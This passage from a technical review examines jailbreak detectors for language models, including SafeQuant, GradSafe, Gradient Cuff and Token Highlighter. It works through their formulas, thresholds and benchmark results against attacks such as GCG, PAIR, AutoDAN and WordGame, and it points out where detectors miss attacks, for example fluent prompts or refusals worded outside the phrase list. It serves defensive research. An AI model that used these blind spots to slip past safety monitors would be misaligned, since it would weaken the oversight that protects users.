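K-means returns its clusters in an arbitrary order. Suppose one group of columns has four rows with the masks (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and the software forms two clusters. The centroids are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the classifier receives the list (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1). For another prompt with the same masks, the software might return the clusters in the opposite order and produce (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0). SafeQuant's support vector machine measures similarity by the distance between lists, which is 2.1 here even though the two prompts are identical after step 3.

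SafeQuant clusters each prompt separately, and Padakandla and colleagues give no rule for ordering the centroids. A fixed random seed may help keep the order consistent, because a given row belongs to the same neuron for every prompt, and clusters that start from the same rows will often but not always come out in a similar order. Accuracy in their tuning experiments was erratic, at 67% with 10 centroids per group, 87% with 20 and 73% with 40, and an unstable order could produce this kind of variation.

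Someone building a similar detector can avoid the problem by clustering the rows of all training prompts together once and storing the centroids. Each prompt's features would then be the share of its rows closest to each centroid. This would also preserve cluster sizes, which SafeQuant drops.

### Results against GradSafe

Two of the four test sets contain disguised requests. WordGame prompts replace the revealing words in a request with unrelated ones and supply a key for decoding them. For example, the model has to work out that "how to lots a unable" means "how to rob a bank". Padakandla and colleagues wrote 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts in this format. They also drew 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, to test the classifier on persuasion and storytelling attacks. For each set, they trained the classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

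| Test set | Protected model | GradSafe F1 | SafeQuant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| WordGame | Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The table compares a trained detector with an untrained one. GradSafe-Adapt offers a fairer comparison on ToxicChat because it also learned from that dataset's training half, and its F1 was only 0.725. GradSafe-Adapt and SafeQuant each caught between 310 and 320 of the 366 unsafe messages in the test half, but GradSafe-Adapt flagged about 195 harmless messages and SafeQuant about 55. Access to labels therefore doesn't explain SafeQuant's lead on ToxicChat. On XSTest, which has no training set, zero-shot GradSafe did better.

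The much larger leads on WildJailbreak and WordGame are harder to interpret, since Padakandla and colleagues did not train GradSafe-Adapt on those prompts. GradSafe's usual threshold also comes from Llama-2, not Llama-3. But a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3 answered 54.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but only 42.6% when GradSafe screened them. The drop suggests that GradSafe blocked about a fifth of these harmless questions, yet it caught only 14% of the WordGame prompts. Raising the threshold would have let more attacks through, and lowering it would have blocked more exam questions. SafeQuant left the exam score almost unchanged.

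SafeQuant made more mistakes on harmless prompts that looked like attacks. If half the WordGame test prompts were harmful, its precision and recall imply that it caught about 94 of 120 harmful prompts and flagged about 20 of 120 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 17%. Padakandla and colleagues also used WordGame to choose the number of centroids and the other settings, so this result may be somewhat optimistic.

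They then ran three attack programs on prompts from the same two datasets. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.

| Attack | WildJailbreak, no detector | GradSafe | SafeQuant | WordGame, no detector | GradSafe | SafeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 35.0 | 15.0 | 5.5 | 100.0 | 83.4 | 5.9 |
| AutoDAN | 38.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 19.9 | 3.8 |

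SafeQuant did best in every case, but these programs optimise a prompt to get a reply from the model, not to lower the detector's score. Such figures also depend heavily on the prompts. GradSafe stopped almost every GCG attack built on WordGame but missed most GCG prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test on the same model.

To test SafeQuant on new material, Padakandla and colleagues left one category of harm at a time out of the training data. Accuracy on the missing category was between 86% and 97% for WordGame prompts, and at least 95% for persuasion prompts from another dataset. They describe these as unseen attacks, but only the subject of the request was new, because the classifier had already trained on the same style of attack.

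### Labels and unfamiliar attacks

Labelled data helps less when the attack is new. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) compared zero-shot GradSafe with a linear probe (a logistic regression on the model's activations). They trained the probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts that included none of the attacks in the test. They set each detector's threshold on harmless ToxicChat messages, aiming for a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. The table gives the average percentage detected across twelve families of jailbreak prompts.

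| Protected model | GradSafe at 1% | Probe at 1% | GradSafe at 5% | Probe at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.0 | 41.6 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.3 | 18.8 | 41.0 | 40.3 |

Training helped most at the strict setting, where the probe detected more than GradSafe on three of the four models. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the two were close except on Mistral. Results on individual attacks could differ greatly from these averages. One attack, SAA, wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. On Llama-2, at the same 5% rate, GradSafe caught 81% of SAA prompts and the probe caught 0.2%. On Llama-3, neither caught even 1%.

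An operator could add examples of the missing attack, but this can weaken detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with SAA-style prompts. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell. An operator who adds examples of a new attack should therefore retest the detector on all the old ones.

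Activation probes are also a serious alternative to SafeQuant. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes trained on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.99 on WildJailbreak, compared with SafeQuant's 0.85. The models and prompt samples differ, so the gap may not be real. But a probe needs no backward pass or clustering, which makes it a sensible first choice for an operator who already has labelled prompts. SafeQuant's extra complexity is worthwhile only if it detects attacks that a probe trained on the same labels misses.

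### Two reference replies

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi at Amazon, needs far fewer labels, with ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts. The method builds one unsafe reference gradient with "Sure" as the reply and another with "Sorry". A new prompt gets a cosine score for each reply, and the detector flags it only if both scores exceed their thresholds. On ToxicChat, the best thresholds were about 0.25 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "Sorry". A prompt that scored 0.30 for "Sure" and 0.35 for "Sorry" would pass, although the "Sure" score alone would have flagged it.

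The second score may not add much. In the toy model with two possible replies, the two scores would be identical, because switching the reply leaves every cosine unchanged. In a real model they differ, but the second score can reduce false alarms only if the two scores wrongly flag different harmless prompts.

The paper's summary reports 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe at comparable recall. The counts below, calculated from the reported percentages, show that this holds only for XSTest.

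| Benchmark | Prompts | Flagged by GradSafe | Flagged with two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 unsafe | 190 | 182 |
| XSTest | 250 safe | 32 | 15 |
| ToxicChat | 366 unsafe | 243 | 266 |
| ToxicChat | 4,717 safe | 79 | 129 |
| AdvBench | 520 unsafe | 516 | 519 |

On XSTest, false alarms fell from 12.8% to 6.0% of the safe questions, but the detector missed 18 unsafe questions instead of 10. The paper gives the false positives as 7.11% and 3.33%, but these are shares of all 450 questions. On ToxicChat, the detector caught 23 more unsafe messages but flagged 50 more harmless ones, and F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.699. AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so it can't measure false alarms.

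The second reply can't be the only cause of these changes. If the "Sure" threshold stays fixed, requiring both scores to pass can only remove flags, yet the number of flags on ToxicChat rose. Chiniya and colleagues also used 20 reference prompts instead of GradSafe's four, and chose new thresholds. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* describes these thresholds in one place as coming from the 20 reference prompts and in another as coming from precision-recall curves for ToxicChat and XSTest. If they came from the curves, the results are optimistic, because the thresholds were fitted to the test data. A fair test of the second reply would keep the 20 references and compare "Sure" alone with both replies.

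The paper describes its main results as averages across its three models, Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-2-7B, but the XSTest figures are the same as those it lists for Llama-2 alone. On newer models, F1 on XSTest was 0.91 for Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.83 and 0.89 for three Qwen3 models, but the paper gives no GradSafe scores for comparison. The second reply may suit a service that receives many harmless questions containing alarming words, like those in XSTest. The ToxicChat result gives no reason to expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

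Three other additions to GradSafe that need no large labelled dataset did not help either when Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tried them on multi-turn conversations. Correcting a score for the surrounding context lowered ROC-AUC from 0.761 to 0.717 at best. Removing the gradient directions typical of harmless conversations lowered it from 0.779 to 0.704 on a smaller sample. Building the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks lowered it from 0.781 to 0.751, though with only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

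### What the forced refusal adds

GradSafe only flags a prompt, and the operator has to decide what happens next. Gradient-Controlled Decoding starts the reply to a flagged prompt with the tokens "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues succeeded with forced refusal openings on a base model, which suggests that this can work well. Still, it guarantees only the opening words. A fixed message, sent without running the model, would rule out a harmful reply, but a forced opening lets the model explain its refusal. When a user asked how to set up a secret camera in a sister's room, the model added that this is illegal without consent.

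The published results don't measure how much protection the forced opening adds. The reported attack success rate fell from 33.6% with GradSafe to 27.3% on ToxicChat and from 0.8% to 0.2% on AdvBench, and rose from 5% to 9% on XSTest. These changes come entirely from detection, because each figure is 100% minus recall, which counts every flagged prompt as stopped and every missed prompt as a successful attack, whatever the model replied. On ToxicChat, this makes the attack success rate higher with GradSafe than with no detector (32.3%, when the model always chose the most probable token), even though blocking prompts can't make more attacks succeed.

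To isolate the effect of the forced opening, researchers would have to generate replies to the same flagged prompts with and without it, and judge both sets. The difference would probably be small for prompts the model already refuses. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* acknowledges that Llama-2 refuses the harmful ToxicChat prompts that the paper presents as successes for its method. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3, only two of the prompts that GradSafe flagged would otherwise have received a harmful reply, so a forced refusal could have prevented at most two harmful replies.

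## Measuring how sharply refusal changes around a prompt

Gradient Cuff samples the protected model's replies to a prompt and to slightly altered copies of it, and flags the prompt if small alterations often turn compliance into refusal. It needs only harmless prompts to set its threshold, whereas GradSafe and the detectors built on it need examples of unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and IBM Research, presented the method at NeurIPS in 2024.

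### The refusal loss and its landscape

The refusal loss of a prompt x is φ(x) = 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. The software estimates it from N sampled replies. If Yᵢ is 1 when reply i contains a refusal phrase and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

f(x) = 1 − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N)/N.

Three refusals in ten replies give f = 0.7. An estimate from ten replies is rough, with a standard error of up to 0.16.

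The list has eight refusal phrases. Some are apologies, such as "I'm sorry", and the others are statements of inability, such as "I cannot". A reply counts as a refusal if any of these phrases appears anywhere in it. A helpful answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" is therefore counted as a refusal, while "That would be illegal, so no" is counted as compliance. Anyone who uses the method with a newer model should first check that the list covers the ways that model refuses.

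Hu and colleagues measured the refusal loss around two sets of prompts, 100 harmless ones and 100 GCG attacks. They drew two random vectors, u and v, with the same dimension as a token embedding, and added αu + βv to the embedding of every token. The multipliers α and β each ran from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001, which gives 1,681 combinations. For each set, they plotted the average refusal loss at each combination as a surface. The surface for the GCG prompts was lower and much steeper than the one for harmless prompts.

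The lower height means the model already refuses some of the attacks, and the steepness suggested a way to catch others that it answers. But each surface averages 100 prompts and covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, so the plots don't show the shape around any single prompt. If the model switches abruptly from complying to refusing around every attack, but at a different distance for each, the average still falls gradually.

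### Estimating a gradient from random shifts

Backpropagation can't supply the gradient of f, because f depends on sampled tokens and phrase matches, which change discretely. With the random draws held fixed, most tiny changes to the embeddings leave f unchanged, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even when a slightly larger change would produce a refusal.

Gradient Cuff uses differences instead. It draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each vector, it adds μuᵢ to every token's embedding, where μ is a small number that sets the step size. The result is a shifted copy of the prompt. The software samples N replies to each copy, calculates the copy's refusal loss fᵢ, and combines the results:

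g(x) = the sum, over all P directions, of [(fᵢ − f(x))/μ] × uᵢ.

The bracket is the slope along one direction, and multiplying it by uᵢ turns it into a vector. If the true gradient is (3, 0), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a slope of 3, so they contribute (3, 3) and (3, −3). The average of these is (3, 0), the correct answer, but their sum is (6, 0). The formula in the paper is a sum, so it should need to be divided by P.

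Because every token receives the same shift, the result is the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens. If two tokens affect the refusal rate in opposite directions, their gradients can cancel out.

### The two checks

Gradient Cuff runs two checks on each prompt:

- The refusal check samples N replies to the original prompt and rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. With N = 10, this takes at least six refusals.
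- The gradient check runs only on prompts that pass. It samples N replies to each of the P shifted copies and rejects the prompt if the norm of g(x) exceeds a threshold t.

A rejected prompt gets a fixed refusal. If the prompt passes both checks, the model answers it as usual. The full procedure takes N × (P + 1) replies, or 110 when N and P are both 10, so it is slow unless the software generates many of them in parallel.

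The operator sets t by running both checks on harmless prompts and choosing an acceptable false positive rate. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, 50 false alarms are acceptable. If the refusal check rejects 12 prompts, the gradient check may reject 38 more, so t is the 39th-largest norm among the remaining prompts. If the refusal check alone rejects more than 50, no value of t can meet the target.

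### A worked example

In the main experiments, N and P were both 10 and μ was 0.02. The embeddings of the 7-billion-parameter models have 4,096 entries. A random vector uᵢ with that many entries has a length of about √4,096 = 64, so each copy lies about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 from the original.

Suppose the model never refuses the original prompt and always refuses all ten copies. Each difference is −1, and dividing by 0.02 gives −50. Each term in the sum is therefore a vector of length 50 × 64 = 3,200. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the sum of the ten terms has length about 3,200 × √10, or 10,119. Dividing by ten gives about 1,012.

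In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report the norms for GCG prompts. On Llama-2, both the median and the 75th percentile are 1,013.24. This matches the averaged figure and is a tenth of what the printed formula would give, so the code almost certainly averages. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should check this in the code before using the published thresholds. Because the two percentiles are identical, the software probably also used the same ten random vectors for many prompts. New vectors for each prompt would make the norm vary by about 11 either way.

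Since the directions are nearly perpendicular, the averaged norm has a simple approximate form:

norm ≈ 320 × √(the sum of the squared changes in refusal loss).

The factor 320 is 64/(0.02 × 10). If a copy "flips" when its refusal loss drops from 1 to 0, the norm depends on the number of flipped copies as follows:

| Copies flipped, out of 10 | Approximate norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 453 |
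| 5 | 716 |
| 10 | 1,012 |

For a 5% target, the threshold was 429.33 on Llama-2 and 131.19 on Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-2 on user-shared conversations. On Llama-2, rejecting a prompt takes at least two flipped copies. On Vicuna, a prompt is rejected if one copy draws five refusals in ten replies while the others stay the same, since 320 × 0.5 = 160. Four refusals give 128, just below the threshold.

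The thresholds come entirely from harmless prompts, so Llama-2's higher threshold means that its replies to some harmless prompts change a lot under small shifts. This fits its tendency to refuse safe questions on XSTest. Even the 25th percentile of the GCG prompts' norms was well above the threshold on both models, at 862 on Llama-2 and 558 on Vicuna, equivalent to about seven and three flipped copies respectively.

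Sampling noise alone can also push the norm above a threshold as low as Vicuna's. If a model answers a harmless prompt with a refusal phrase 10% of the time, whatever the shift, the true gradient is zero. But the number of refusals in ten replies varies by chance, and the norm exceeds 131 roughly two times in five. Harmless prompts that the model occasionally refuses can therefore cause false alarms.

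### What the error theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate g(x) is within ε of the true gradient of the refusal loss. Using more directions reduces both δ and ε, and using more replies reduces δ. The printed sum would keep growing with P, so the theorem can hold only for the averaged version.

The theorem assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means that, for some fixed number L, moving the embeddings by a distance s changes the gradient by at most L × s. The refusal loss can therefore curve but can't jump. Without this assumption, the change in loss over a finite step may be unrelated to the slope at the starting point. Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere within a distance of 1 from the prompt and 0 beyond. The gradient at the prompt is zero, but the shifted copies, at a distance of 1.28, all have a loss of 0, so the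 estimated norm is 1,012. Halving μ would put the copies at a distance of 0.64, where the loss is still 1, and the estimate would fall to zero.

Strictly speaking, the experiments violate the assumption because they used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.899 and "Sorry" has 0.101, top-p sampling keeps both. If a tiny shift raises "Sure" to 0.901, it keeps only "Sure". The chance of "Sorry" then drops from about 10% to zero, so the refusal loss can jump.

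Even for a smooth landscape, the guarantee is very weak at the settings used. The proof gives the error as the sum of three terms:

ε = √d × L × μ + r + √d × e/μ.

Here d is the embedding dimension and e is the error in the estimated refusal loss. The first term comes from curvature over the step, r from too few directions, and the last term from too few replies. When d is 4,096 and P is 10, the proof requires r to be at least 61 times the size of the true gradient. Reducing r to the size of the gradient with 90% confidence would take about 369,000 directions. The last term is 3,200 × e. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, e is 0.5 under the proof's inequality with ten replies and 90% confidence, which makes the last term 1,600, more than the largest norm in the table above.

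The norm can still work as a detection score, because it only needs to be higher for attacks than for harmless prompts. With ten directions, the estimate would be about 20 times too long even on a perfectly straight slope, but this factor is the same for every prompt, so the threshold can be scaled to match. The theorem doesn't cover whether attacks score higher, so this has to be tested by experiment.

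### Detection rates on Llama-2 and Vicuna

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, each built from the same 100 AdvBench instructions. They also tested 100 harmless instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The figures below are percentages of prompts refused, averaged over five runs, with a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
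|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8 | 89.2 |
| AutoDAN | 84.2 | 49.2 |
| PAIR | 77.0 | 69.4 |
| TAP | 95.0 | 57.0 |
| Base64 | 80.2 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 94.6 | 81.1 |
| Average over attacks | 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Harmless | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The paper calls these true and false positive rates, but they also count prompts that pass both checks and are then refused by the model. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks without a detector. The translations were into German, French, Swedish and Chinese, which the paper groups under "low-resource" languages although all four are common online.

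Removing the gradient check shows how much it contributes.

| Version | Llama-2, attacks | Llama-2, harmless | Vicuna, attacks | Vicuna, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Both checks, 1% target | 79.7 | 1.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Both checks, 5% target | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

On Vicuna, the refusal check adds only about 6 points to what the model refuses anyway, and the gradient check adds another 45. On Llama-2, the gradient check adds 18.5 points. It catches 61% of the attacks that would otherwise get through on Llama-2 and 63% on Vicuna, so the overall gap between the models comes mostly from Llama-2 refusing more often.

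Results for a single attack can depend heavily on the threshold. In another experiment on Vicuna, Hu and colleagues lowered the target false positive rate from 5% to 3.4%. The refusal rate for AutoDAN prompts dropped from 49.2% to 24.0%, while the rate for GCG prompts barely changed, at 86.6%. The false positive rate on the test prompts fell by less than one point. Many AutoDAN prompts must therefore have gradient norms close to the threshold. One plausible reason is that AutoDAN writes readable text whose effect is spread over many words, while a GCG suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens.

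The tests on models outside the Llama-2 family were small. Hu and colleagues used Base64 prompts and GCG suffixes that they had built for Vicuna. On Gemma-7B, Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate from 89% to 91% for GCG and from 1% to 66% for Base64. On Qwen2-7B, the rate rose from 76% to 97% for GCG and from 3% to 100% for Base64. Both models already refused most of the GCG prompts without Gradient Cuff, so nearly all the evidence comes from the Base64 prompts. The paper gives no false positive rates for these two models, which makes a refusal rate of 100% hard to interpret.

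### False alarms on other kinds of prompt

The Chatbot Arena prompts are an easy test of false alarms. Hu and colleagues removed very short messages, messages the site had marked as toxic, and anything that wasn't an instruction. The remaining prompts were requests such as writing Python code to process a file.

On the MMLU exam, Llama-2 scored 37.8% and Vicuna 46.2% with Gradient Cuff. With a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts made of improbable text, they scored 41.1% and 48.7%. A filter that only rejects questions can't add correct answers, so the models must score at least about that well without any defence. Gradient Cuff therefore lowered accuracy by at least about 3.3 points for Llama-2 and 2.5 for Vicuna. For Llama-2, this is about 8% of the questions it would have answered correctly, well above the 2.2% false positive rate on Chatbot Arena prompts. Hu and colleagues found no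 loss of accuracy on the questions that passed the checks.

Harmless prompts with alarming words cause more false alarms. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced the MTK detector, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set Gradient Cuff's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless instructions. At that threshold, Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG prompts, but it also flagged 12% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse. Adding such prompts, labelled as harmless, to Gradient Cuff's training data cut these false alarms to 8% but also lowered detection to 85%. The false alarms make sense because the norm measures how sharply refusal changes around a prompt. If a model answers a shop owner's question about shoplifting methods but comes close to refusing, a small shift may be enough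 to make it refuse.

The same researchers also tested Gradient Cuff against ten attacks on four models, and it did far worse than in its original evaluation. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.647 on Llama-2, 0.668 on Vicuna, 0.600 on Mistral-7B and 0.432 on Llama-3-8B, the last of which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Its ROC-AUC for GCG on Llama-2 was 0.570, although it had stopped 98.8% of GCG attacks on that model in Hu and colleagues' test.

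Part of the gap may come from the harmless prompts, which included some from OR-Bench. The scoring may also contribute, because ROC-AUC needs one number per prompt and Gradient Cuff makes two separate checks. If the norm alone is the score, an attack that the model always refuses scores zero, because the model also refuses every shifted copy. The attack then ranks as harmless, although the refusal check would have rejected it. This would lower ROC-AUC the most on a model that refuses most attacks, as Llama-3 does. A fairer single score would give the highest possible value to every prompt that fails the refusal check.

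### Refusal phrases and harmful replies

The results in Hu and colleagues' main tables treat any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Such a reply might also be gibberish, a misunderstanding or a harmless answer to a different question. In an appendix, the researchers therefore asked GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, whether the attacks had succeeded. These are the percentages for Vicuna:

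| Judge | No defence | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 76.7 | 25.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4 | 46.4 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 42.5 | 11.7 | 24.1 |

According to GPT-4, about 40% of the attacks that count as successes by the phrase method didn't produce a jailbreak. Gradient Cuff still does well by this stricter standard, cutting the success rate by 72%, compared with 66% by the phrase method. On Llama-2, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 was 16.2% without a defence and 2.8% with Gradient Cuff. GradSafe, by contrast, stopped only 2 of 253 otherwise successful attacks on Llama-3 in the test described earlier. The models and attacks differ, but Gradient Cuff did stop attacks that would otherwise have produced jailbreaks.

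The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between defences. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. It looks much weaker than Gradient Cuff on Llama-2 when judged by the phrase method, with an attack success rate of 23.7% against 11.7%. With GPT-4 as the judge, SmoothLLM does slightly better, at 1.9% against 2.8%. Hu and colleagues explain that the character changes often destroy the meaning of the request, so the model doesn't refuse but has nothing harmful to answer. The changes also damage harmless prompts, and SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's MMLU accuracy to 30.3%.

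More recent work on evaluation supports separating the two measures. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) recommends reporting how often a model complies alongside how often it fails to refuse, because a reply that doesn't refuse may be evasive rather than compliant. Decisions about how to apply the grader's rubric changed the non-refusal rate by 16.3 points, even though the grader stayed the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that popular automatic judges define a successful jailbreak differently.

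Gradient Cuff uses the phrase list in its detector as well as in its evaluation. If a model refuses in words that aren't on the list, the refusal loss stays at 1 for the prompt and every copy, so the norm is zero and the prompt passes. Replacing the phrase search with a small classifier would fix this, but the classifier would have to run on up to 110 replies per prompt.

### Gradient or fragility?

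Despite the method's name, the gradient norm may simply measure how easily noise makes the model refuse. In the approximation above, the norm depends only on how much the refusal rate changes in each copy, and not on the gradient's direction, which is all that GradSafe uses. Chen, a co-author of Gradient Cuff, later described the norm as quantifying changes in the landscape under random perturbations. That description fits what the software computes better than "the slope at a point" does.

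One of Hu and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. They raised the number of sampled replies per prompt from 10 to 40 in two ways. Increasing the number of directions from one to seven, with N kept at 5 replies, raised the average refusal rate for attacks by 13.7 points. Keeping one direction and increasing N from 5 to 20 raised it by only 2.6 points. The theorem predicts that more directions help, but so does the simpler explanation that each additional shift is another chance to get a refusal.

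The idea that jailbreak prompts are fragile is older than Gradient Cuff and underlies SmoothLLM. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had shown by 2023 that many attacks break easily, especially those that optimise individual tokens, as GCG does. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. An attacker usually starts with a request that the model refuses and alters it repeatedly until one version works. Working versions are therefore rare and surrounded by versions that fail, so a random change to a working prompt will probably produce one that the model refuses. Harmless prompts are not produced this way, and most prompts similar to them are also harmless.

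To test this, they added noise to the embeddings of successful jailbreak prompts and tried strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. For every jailbreak prompt they sampled, at least one strength made the model refuse, but no strength did so for harmless prompts. Noise on the last token of the prompt worked better than noise on its most harmful words, and changing one randomly chosen entry of the embedding worked as well as changing 20.

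Lin, Niu and colleagues expected weak noise to have no effect, moderate noise to produce refusals and strong noise to produce gibberish. Only the prediction about strong noise held. At noise levels too weak to produce gibberish, refusals and normal answers alternated irregularly as the noise grew. If the refusal probability really varies this irregularly, the slope at the prompt is a poor guide to where the refusals are, and the theorem's smoothness assumption is badly wrong. But the alternation may partly reflect chance. If the researchers sampled only one reply at each strength, a refusal probability that stayed near one half would produce the same irregular pattern. Sampling several replies at each strength would distinguish the two cases.

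Their detector searches for any noise that makes the model refuse and flags the prompt as soon as it finds one, without estimating a slope. The search starts by moving a token's embedding towards a few "anchor" tokens, which the researchers had found near most of the successful disruptions. On Llama-2, three anchor tokens accounted for about 90% of these disruptions. If none of the moves works, the search tries random strengths until it reaches a fixed limit.

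The researchers compared this search with SmoothLLM and with RESTA, a variant of SmoothLLM that adds noise to embeddings instead of changing characters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over GCG, PAIR and three newer attack methods.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 44.4 | 57.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 46.8 | 21.6 | 44.4 |
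| RESTA | 31.0 | 7.0 | 33.4 |
| Noise search | 7.6 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

Adding noise to the embeddings worked better than adding it to the text, and flagging a prompt on a single refusal worked better than combining the replies to noisy copies. Gradient Cuff also adds noise to the embeddings, and on Llama-2 it needs only two flipped copies out of ten to flag a prompt, which is close to flagging on a single refusal. These two features may explain its lead over SmoothLLM without reference to gradients. The comparison did not include Gradient Cuff, so it doesn't show whether the noise search is better than Gradient Cuff.

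The noise search was least effective against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies and writes fluent prompts. It detected between 52% and 68% of the successful AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, depending on the model, but at least 87% of those from each of the other four attacks. Gradient Cuff also did worst on fluent prompts, the ones AutoDAN wrote for Vicuna. Both detectors depend on jailbreak prompts being fragile, and prompts that work because of their overall meaning are probably less fragile than those that work because of particular tokens.

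A rule that flags a prompt after a single refusal can also flag harmless prompts. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing a prompt on each attempt, 50 attempts will produce at least one refusal about 40% of the time. The noise search flagged no more than 2% of the prompts in two sets of ordinary instructions, so the model must refuse such prompts far less than 1% of the time. Lin, Niu and colleagues did not report results on XSTest or OR-Bench, where models refuse harmless questions far more often.

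It would be easy to test whether Gradient Cuff needs its gradient, because the 110 replies it samples for each prompt already provide a simpler score, the number of refusals among the shifted copies. If that count separated attacks from harmless prompts as well as the gradient norm does, an operator could drop the gradient formula and stop sampling as soon as the count reached its limit.

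## Locating the tokens that push a model toward compliance

Token Highlighter, like Gradient Cuff, alters a prompt's embeddings and relies on the model to refuse the altered version. Gradient Cuff shifts every token's embedding in random directions, while Token Highlighter uses a gradient to choose some tokens and shrinks their embeddings. Hu and colleagues presented Token Highlighter at the AAAI conference in 2025.

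Token Highlighter always has the model answer the altered prompt and doesn't label the original as safe or unsafe. It is therefore a mitigation method, though it also provides an explanation in the form of the list of chosen tokens. Chen, who co-authored both Token Highlighter and Gradient Cuff, describes the first as a mitigation framework and the second as a detection method. An operator who wants to use Token Highlighter as a detector has to add a decision rule.

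### The affirmation loss and a token's influence

Token Highlighter pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The affirmation loss is the negative log-probability of that reply:

affirmation loss = −log p(affirmative reply | prompt).

A token's influence is the norm of this loss's gradient with respect to the token's embedding. The rest of the procedure has two settings, α and β, both between 0 and 1:

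1. Rank the n tokens of the prompt by influence and select the top α × n.
2. Multiply the embeddings of the selected tokens by β and leave the others unchanged.
3. Generate the reply from the resulting embeddings.

Step 2 is soft removal. In the main experiments, α was 0.25, and β was 0.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.3 for Vicuna-7B.

The gradient norm has no sign, so it identifies the tokens to which the affirmative reply is most sensitive, whether they make that reply more or less likely. Some of the selected tokens may therefore be pushing the model toward refusal.

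### A worked example

The harmless prompt "Please tell me how to make apple juice. Begin your answer with 'Sure, here is'." has 20 tokens if every word and punctuation mark counts as one. With α = 0.25, Token Highlighter selects five of them. The influences below are invented.

| Token | Influence | Multiplier (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Begin | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Please | 4.1 | 0.5 |
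| how | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| final full stop | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| answer | 3.4 | 1 |
| the other 14 tokens | below 3.4 | 1 |

If the first two entries in the embedding of "Sure" are 0.8 and −0.4, they become 0.4 and −0.2. The embedding of "answer" does not change, although its influence is almost the same as the full stop's.

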